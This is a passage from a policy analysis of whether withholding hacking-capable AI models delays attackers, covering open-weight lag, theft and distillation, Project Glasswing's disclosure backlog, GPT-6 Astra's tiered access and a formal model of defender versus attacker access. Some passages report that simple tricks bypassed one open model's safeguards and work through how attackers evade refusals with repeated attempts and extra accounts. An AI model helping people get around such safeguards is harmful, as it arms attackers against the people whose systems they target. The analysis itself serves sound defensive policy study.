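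People also don't reliably learn from visible harm. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. NotPetya still succeeded after WannaCry. Some first attacks may also do irreversible damage, leaving no opportunity to learn from a smaller one.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to withhold the capability but show defenders what it can do. With a defender's permission, a company can run the withheld model against the defender's systems and hand over the results. Alexanian wants a standing channel through which AI developers can do the same for biology, so that the people who have to respond hear of a discovery before it is published. The Lloyds case suggests that some organisations will ignore even a successful break-in, so an authority such as a banking regulator may have to require them to change.

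## How long can an AI developer's lead over attackers last?

A developer that withholds a model stays ahead of attackers only until they can get something good enough for the attack they have in mind. They have five main ways to get it:

- A rival company releases a comparable model.
- A developer publishes the weights of one.
- Somebody steals the withheld model's weights.
- Another developer trains a model on the withheld model's outputs, a technique called distillation.
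- Somebody who has permission to use the model misuses it, or lets an outsider in.

Commey calls this an adequate substitute and defines it for a particular task. A model may be able to find software flaws but not carry out a whole break-in, so a developer can be months ahead in one skill and have no lead in another.

### A rival after sixteen days

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

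The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack, The Last Ones. The model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI counts both models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

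Sixteen days is too little time to train such a model, so OpenAI must have been well into developing its own before Anthropic announced anything. Secrecy about how Mythos Preview works could not have prevented this.

However, not every attacker could necessarily use GPT-5.5 as a substitute. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say they test closed American models with the safeguards switched off. Attackers using the public versions have to get past those safeguards without losing their accounts.

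### How far behind are open-weight models?

Neither obstacle would stop an attacker who had an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The second used simulated networks. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second test weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

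The true gap may be slightly smaller, since AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with open models.

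Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks just over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. Edwards and Emberson used an index of general ability that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of three months the previous October. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,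 safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

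| Measurement | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release |

The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, and there is no sign in the October figure that it has shrunk since July. But these researchers used different tests and models, so the rows do not form a trend.

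The lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer than the release dates suggest.

All these measurements show how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now, which may be a poor guide to how long today's best model will stay ahead. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

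### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was still well behind the strongest American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

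Kimi K3 was also far behind at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has to trigger the flaw, gain control over the browser's memory, and then run arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never completed the last stage, while the strongest models completed it for about 20 flaws. Attackers who wanted a browser exploit still had no open model that could adequately replace the strongest ones.

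Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer a few weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI, which had independently judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

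It is less clear that GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's six to seven months could be counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which were out by mid-September, or from mid-October, when Lee and Barry published. The first count gives February or March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the second gives about the time of the announcement.

GLM-5.3 is already good enough for some serious attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes helped the model find the vulnerabilities, but attackers can read them too.

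In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would also have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. He still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it. The disclosures don't show whether he was wrong, since defenders disclose flaws too and it isn't clear from a disclosure which model, if any, found the flaw.

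### Did attackers need Mythos Preview to find flaws?

The security firm AISLE claimed that small open models could detect the flaws Mythos Preview was best known for finding. If so, attackers already had a substitute when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it doesn't have a withheld model and gains if customers believe they don't need one.

AISLE gave the models a great deal of help by selecting the code for them. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, or small units of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A model recognises that flaw 95% of the time but also raises a false alarm about 5% of sound functions. It will look excellent if a researcher shows it only the flawed function. If it checks the whole program, it will raise about 1,000 false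 alarms, and somebody has to sort through them. (The numbers are invented.)

Attackers could automate some of the work of separating real flaws from false alarms, for example by checking whether each suspected flaw crashes the program. A cheap model might then be useful even if many of its reports were wrong. But testing a model on selected code cannot show whether the whole process would work or what it would cost.

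Anthropic's own earlier work is better evidence that attackers could already find flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anyone who could get around that model's safeguards had a capable tool for finding flaws two months before Mythos Preview was announced.

Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit the bugs it found. Anthropic gave it hundreds of chances to turn dozens of them into exploits, and it succeeded with two. Neither exploit could escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic's lead was therefore probably much larger in building exploits, which AISLE's test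 did not measure, than in finding flaws.

### Theft, distillation and borrowed access

The measurements of open-weight lag leave out theft because a stolen model has no release date. A thief who copies the weights gets the withheld model itself, possibly on the day the developer finishes training it. As with other digital secrets, the developer may not notice the theft. Its lead over a skilled thief depends on how well it protects the weights, even if its rivals progress slowly.

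Distillation takes longer because the copier needs to collect many of the model's answers and then train on them. Restricting access makes those answers hard to collect. Safeguards on a public model may have a similar effect on dangerous skills, since a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 scored only 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

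Preventing distillation would not stop a developer that can produce hacking ability on its own. Z.ai told KrASIA that GLM-5.3's hacking ability appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and trained the model on longer and more varied software projects. If that is right, training a model to program better may also make it better at hacking.

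Misusing authorised access can be the fastest way for attackers to gain the capability, since they don't need a new model. A partner's employee can misuse the model on the first day, and a stolen password may let an outsider do the same. There were reports in 2026 of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, but such access would not by itself mean that anyone had copied the weights or attacked a real target. A developer that spots an intruder can close the account, but it cannot take back stolen weights.

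### Why some attackers wait longer than others

A particular attacker may need more or less time than the gap between two release dates. Someone who relies on an open model must get hardware to run it, connect it to hacking tools and learn to use the results. Someone else may have stolen a better model months earlier.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they can devote to an attack. A well-funded state may be strong in all six. Its experts may be able to do much of what the withheld model does, so a copy may mainly let it work faster and at a larger scale.

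A state can also try several routes at once. In Commey's model, each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any given period, and the attacker uses whichever succeeds first. These chances add up, so if a single route would take r months on average, the first of n equally good and independent routes would succeed after r/n months on average. The next table uses an invented r of 12 months.

| Routes the attacker can try | Average wait | Chance of success within three months |
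|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 22% |
| 2 | 6 months | 39% |
| 4 | 3 months | 63% |

A developer that closed one of four independent routes would lengthen the average wait only from three months to four. Real routes are not fully independent, because a published technique can help a rival company and an open-weight developer at the same time.

Criminal groups rarely have the means to train a leading model, but they can quickly adopt an open one. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around its restrictions that same month, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, the director of SaferAI, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. A competent gang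 may therefore have to wait little longer than it takes open-weight models to catch up with the leading ones.

An amateur usually waits longer, because the largest open models need far more computing power than a home machine has, and because an amateur may not know what to do with an exploit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. The wait could be much shorter if a criminal rents out access to a large open model to anyone who wants it.

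The share of a delay that holds attackers back, h in the earlier arithmetic, therefore differs by attacker. Suppose a developer withholds a model for a year. A state steals the weights after three months, a gang starts using an open substitute after six, and an amateur finds no other way to get the capability. Then h is 0.25 for the state, 0.5 for the gang and 1 for the amateur. Withholding the model for a second year would not delay the state or the gang any further.

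## What have staged releases of AI models achieved so far?

AI developers have tried three ways of holding attackers back. OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time in 2019. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. In September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited the model's strongest hacking capabilities to users it had vetted. Most of the evidence on all three comes from the companies themselves.

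### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 could continue almost any piece of writing in a convincing style. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to produce fake news articles, impersonate others online, or write spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore published the smallest version first, and used the time before each later release to study the risks with outside researchers.

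| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 0 |
| May | 355 million | about 80 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

Partner institutions could study the withheld versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector for machine-written text and watched for signs of misuse.

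Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five of them. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 of computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI withheld its own full-size model for another 75 days, during which anyone could download the replica.

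Defenders didn't have a finished protective measure either. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 950 machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are by humans. OpenAI found that detectors worked better when trained on the larger model's output, so outsiders building a good detector needed the model that OpenAI was withholding.

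When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That does not show that the delay prevented misuse, because the replica had been public for 75 days and attackers who wanted a full-size model already had one. They may have had little interest in it, or OpenAI may not have been able to see what they were doing. The partners produced useful research during the delay, but no website or newspaper had to change anything as a result.

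### Fifty organisations and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. Through the project, Anthropic gave early access to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and several other large companies, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

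The early findings included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

The defenders given early access to Mythos Preview had only a short head start, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed it sixteen days later. At least one group also gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The case for early access therefore depends on how much the defenders fixed in the first weeks.

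### What happened to 23,019 possible flaws

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many commercial products depend on such projects, though the maintainers are often volunteers. A second Anthropic post, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the position on 22 May:

1. The model had produced 23,019 candidates, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
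2. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, and 1,094 to be of high or critical severity.
3. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers. It was still preparing to report another 827.
4. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

About 175 of the 530 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, and only the model had rated their severity. Nine in ten of the candidates that were checked turned out to be real flaws, but the model had overrated the severity of about a third of those. If the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones, the 6,202 candidates include about 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is too high if reviewers started with the most convincing candidates.

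Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the flaws it reported. Most reports were recent, and its disclosure policy allows maintainers 90 days. It might have missed repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by the many poor AI-generated reports they received from other people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

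Anthropic also says that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only the 75 patched flaws, it leaves out the 455 that were still open, including the slowest to fix. The average for all the flaws will then be longer, but nobody can calculate it until maintainers have dealt with the rest.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that something in the data seemed "fishy" and objected that the company was asking readers to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic partly answers this objection by publishing a hash for each flaw it reports or plans to report. A hash is a short string calculated from the full details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. A match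 proves that Anthropic had already written the details down when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

### Why companies were faster than volunteers

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws of all severities in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, so their overall repair rate can't be compared with the 75 out of 530.

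Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, offers a better comparison. Anthropic says customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code. A company's engineers can see a finding the same day, know what the code is supposed to do, and can test a repair on their own systems. Their employer can also take them off other work. When volunteers maintain the code, someone at a security firm first has to reproduce the flaw and write a report. A volunteer then has to judge this report from a stranger, often in spare time, and prepare a release for users they may never have met.

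Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. Companies could therefore do a lot of repair work without the withheld model, and many of them may have acted more because of Anthropic's warning than because of early access. Customers who pay for a repair tool are probably also the most ready to make repairs.

The large vendors also increased their patching. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft averaged around 100 security fixes a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it released over 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, bringing its total for the year past 5,100. Microsoft credits AI tools for the volume. It is a Glasswing partner, but its fixes don't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

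### Sixty-three days before general release

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that a general release would require very strong safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

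A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. Early access had lasted 63 days for the first partners and one week for the new ones. The US government later ordered the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, under export-control rules. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted users.

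By a rough calculation, little of the repair work could reach users in 63 days. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Adding Anthropic's figure of two weeks for the maintainer to write the patch brings the total to 57 days. A maintainer would therefore have had to hear about a flaw by 13 April for the typical organisation to have patched it by 9 June. This estimate is optimistic, since the two weeks probably exclude the slowest repairs and the 43 days concern flaws that organisations have most reason to patch quickly. Organisations fully patched only 26% of those flaws, according to the Verizon report.

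Software that updates itself can do much better. Mozilla repaired Firefox before shipping version 150, and companies like Cloudflare can protect customers by changing their own servers. The 63 days therefore gave the most help to organisations that control both the code and the machines it runs on, and the least to users of volunteer projects, which depend on a chain of other people.

Exclusive access ended on 9 June, but the end of the defenders' head start is harder to date. Some attackers would still have had to defeat Fable 5's safeguards to gain the full capability, and others were using different models.

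### A clearinghouse that can't order repairs

The American government tried to solve the coordination problem with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in mid-July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The law firm Steptoe (2026) summarises its tasks under the order as coordinating scanning for flaws, checking the flaws it receives, and deciding which repairs and patches should come first.

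This could help with several of Glasswing's problems. If three companies scan the same program, the maintainer may get three reports of one flaw, each describing it differently. Someone who sees all three can combine them. In August, CISA opened a tool to recognise duplicates and help validate reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The order also directs CISA to widen access to government security tools, which may include advanced AI models, for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, according to American Banker.

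But Gold Eagle cannot make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a coordinating body and says the government had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. A central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, so companies have reason to withhold theirs. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* also says its success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown but the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

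Gold Eagle may be most useful for choosing what to patch. On 28 October, Jay Gazlay of CISA said that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He said that organisations can safely ignore most flaws and should concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have used. The White House gave no count of flaws received or repaired when it launched Gold Eagle, so the programme's effect on exposure is still unknown.

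### The backlog in November

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported more than three times as many open-source flaws as it had by May. The next table covers flaws of every severity, so its figures are larger than the 530 and 75 above. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list message that quotes the company's dashboard. The November totals come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

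| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent after an outside check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without one | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports sent | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Sent but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still open tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic sent an average of about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. They won't have to fix all of it, since some of the unchecked reports are false alarms and some real flaws are harmless in practice.

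Anthropic had expected many more patches as the 90-day limits approached. By 20 August, the limit had passed for every report it had sent by 22 May. If all 629 patches in the November total belonged to those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have repaired 39% of them, and the true share is almost certainly lower because many patches must have been for later reports. (Anthropic may since have removed some of the 1,596 as duplicates, which would raise the share somewhat.)

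Outside researchers count even fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found 5,276 unique flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September but only 15 fixes. Nobody has publicly reconciled Garrity's 217 with Anthropic's 629. The two counts may use different rules, since Anthropic's dashboard includes a repair even if the maintainer never replied or published an advisory. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also acknowledges that some totals fell between October and November because many reported findings duplicated others from Anthropic.

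Garrity told Resilient Cyber that he did not dispute that the findings were real, and that the bottleneck was what happens after somebody finds a flaw. In his November report, he added that Anthropic has shifted much of the sorting onto the maintainers it promised to help. The company reviewed only about 6,000 of its first 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves.

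Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic to sort. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Across all projects, Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% as real, a much better result. Curl has had years of intense scrutiny, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find. The reviewers' figure also includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will decide not to fix.

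While these reports wait, other people can find the same flaws. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen this happen several times with flaws that AI tools had identified. They now plan frequent small releases instead of saving fixes for a large one. Anthropic is holding confirmed flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. The maintainers have not started work on those, so an attacker who finds one with another model faces no defence.

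Ready-made patches would help maintainers most, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches for their own code. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Those customers get patches sooner, but they risk installing a bad one and have to watch for problems themselves.

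### Did attacks increase?

Public counts show far more known flaws in 2026 but no matching rise in known attacks. By mid-November, about 95,000 flaws had received an identifier that year, and roughly 200 had entered CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are using. A Hackaday column (2026) found only 26 Microsoft flaws in the catalogue by October, when the company had already fixed more than 4,000. On the Open Source Security (2026) podcast, Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 had not grown from the previous year.

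The ratio is low partly because so many flaws are being discovered. If defenders find and report thousands of flaws that attackers would never have noticed, the share under attack falls even if the number of attacks stays the same. Garrity's half-year figure also ends in June, three weeks after the general release of Fable 5, so it provides almost no evidence about what followed.

Counts of exploited flaws also lag behind the attacks. In November, Google reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been using a flaw in VMware's vCenter software since at least early September, more than two months before a patch was released. A count of known attacks made in October would have missed it. Skilled groups may be using or saving other flaws that defenders haven't noticed yet.

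There is better evidence that attackers have changed how they work. Google and Mandiant found AI agents carrying out whole stages of real intrusions, according to Help Net Security. In at least one operation, the attackers no longer needed a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. This makes the large number of new patches more dangerous to anyone slow to install them.

It is much harder to connect an attack to a particular release. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that in November intruders got into systems at the FBI, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, the CIA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies have said little about how. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, citing the *New York Times*, says investigators believe the hackers in the intelligence case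 may have used ARTEX, an AI tool reportedly developed by a Chinese engineer. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that Mythos Preview was involved or that a longer delay would have prevented the breach. Gazlay points out that many attackers still get in with tools they already know, and a stolen password works whether or not anyone has released a better model.

The flat count has several possible explanations. Glasswing may have removed the flaws that attackers would have used, the safeguards may have stopped the attackers, or the attackers may not have needed new flaws. Researchers could narrow this down by comparing attacks on products whose makers had early access with attacks on similar products whose makers did not, before and after each release. A greater fall in attacks on the first group would suggest that early access helped, but it could also mean that attackers had moved on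 to easier targets, so the researchers would need to check whether attacks on the second group rose.

### GPT-6 Astra and access by user

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. Two days later it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers gets the full capability, and the company plans to loosen the restrictions for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. It had already run Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for vetted users that Just Security describes as a parallel to Glasswing.

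A delay in time and a split by user protect people in different ways.

| | Delay in time | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets at first | Nothing | The model without its most dangerous uses |
| What ends the protection | The release date, or a substitute before then | A way around the refusals or the vetting, or a substitute |
| What defenders have to do | Finish their repairs before the release | Pass the vetting, then make their repairs |
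| What the developer can change later | The release date | The rules for each group of users, at any time |

A split has no fixed length (L in the earlier arithmetic). It can protect people for years if attackers can't get around the refusals, or it can fail within hours. The protection also varies by attacker, because some are better at disguising a request or passing as a security professional.

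Suppose the safeguards let through 1% of an attacker's requests. An attacker who can try 100 times without consequences has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If each refusal also brings a 10% chance that the developer closes the account, the chance of getting an answer before losing the account falls to about 9%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets back to about 62%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, although a method that works once will often work again. Monitoring and identity checks can therefore matter as much as refusals.

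A split gives everyone the model's ordinary uses immediately, which weakens the commercial pressure to end the restriction early. The developer can also adjust the split as evidence comes in, provided the model stays on the developer's servers. Honest users who need the blocked skills but have not passed the vetting lose out, because the safeguards cannot easily distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's.

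Anthropic has moved in the same direction, replacing its delay with access that depends on the user. On 6 October it launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, each with looser restrictions on security work than the public gets, and said it would transfer Glasswing's members to one of them. Three months after Astra's release, outsiders still have to rely largely on each company's word that its limits on who gets access are holding.

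## When does withholding a model hurt defenders more than attackers?

Limits on who may use a model also keep out honest people. A hospital that hasn't passed a company's vetting has to wait, while an attacker may have other ways to get something similar. In the earlier arithmetic, a delay lengthens exposure when defenders lose a larger share of the time than attackers do, so that c is greater than h. Commey used a mathematical model to work out when this happens.

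He argues that restricting a model delays defenders more than attackers if well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal the model's weights, distil it or buy access through an intermediary. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers usually can't do any of these things, and most wouldn't break the law to try.

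### Who waits longer?

Commey assumes that while a developer withholds its model, each group's chance of finding an adequate substitute stays constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. For illustration, he sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (λ_S) and 0.70 for defenders (λ_D), which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

His Proposition 1 compares how long each group has the capability under restriction. Later years count for less, according to a discount rate ρ. A group that finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible waits gives

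A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

A rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, while anyone who had the model from the start would get 2.86. Restriction reduces access for both groups, but defenders lose about two discounted months more than attackers.

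Proposition 2 asks who would gain more by a given date if the developer released the model now. Release makes a difference only to people who would not have found a substitute by then. The chance that a group is still without one after t years is e^(−λt). If q is the usefulness of the capability to that group, its expected gain from release is

ΔC = q × e^(−λt).

When the capability is equally useful to both groups, the slower group gains more. When it isn't, defenders gain more only if q_D/q_S is greater than e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t). The table shows the gains after one year for the baseline rates and for two counter-examples from Commey in which release helps attackers more.

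| Case | λ_S | λ_D | q_S | q_D | Gain to attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.387 | 0.497 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Attackers are faster but get more use from the model | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the second row, attackers would wait five years on average for a substitute and defenders eight months, so release gives attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. This could describe a gang with few engineers attacking a technology company that trains its own models. In the third row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. Attackers gain more from release at first, but for any date more than about 13 months away, defenders gain more, because most attackers would have found a substitute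 by then anyway.

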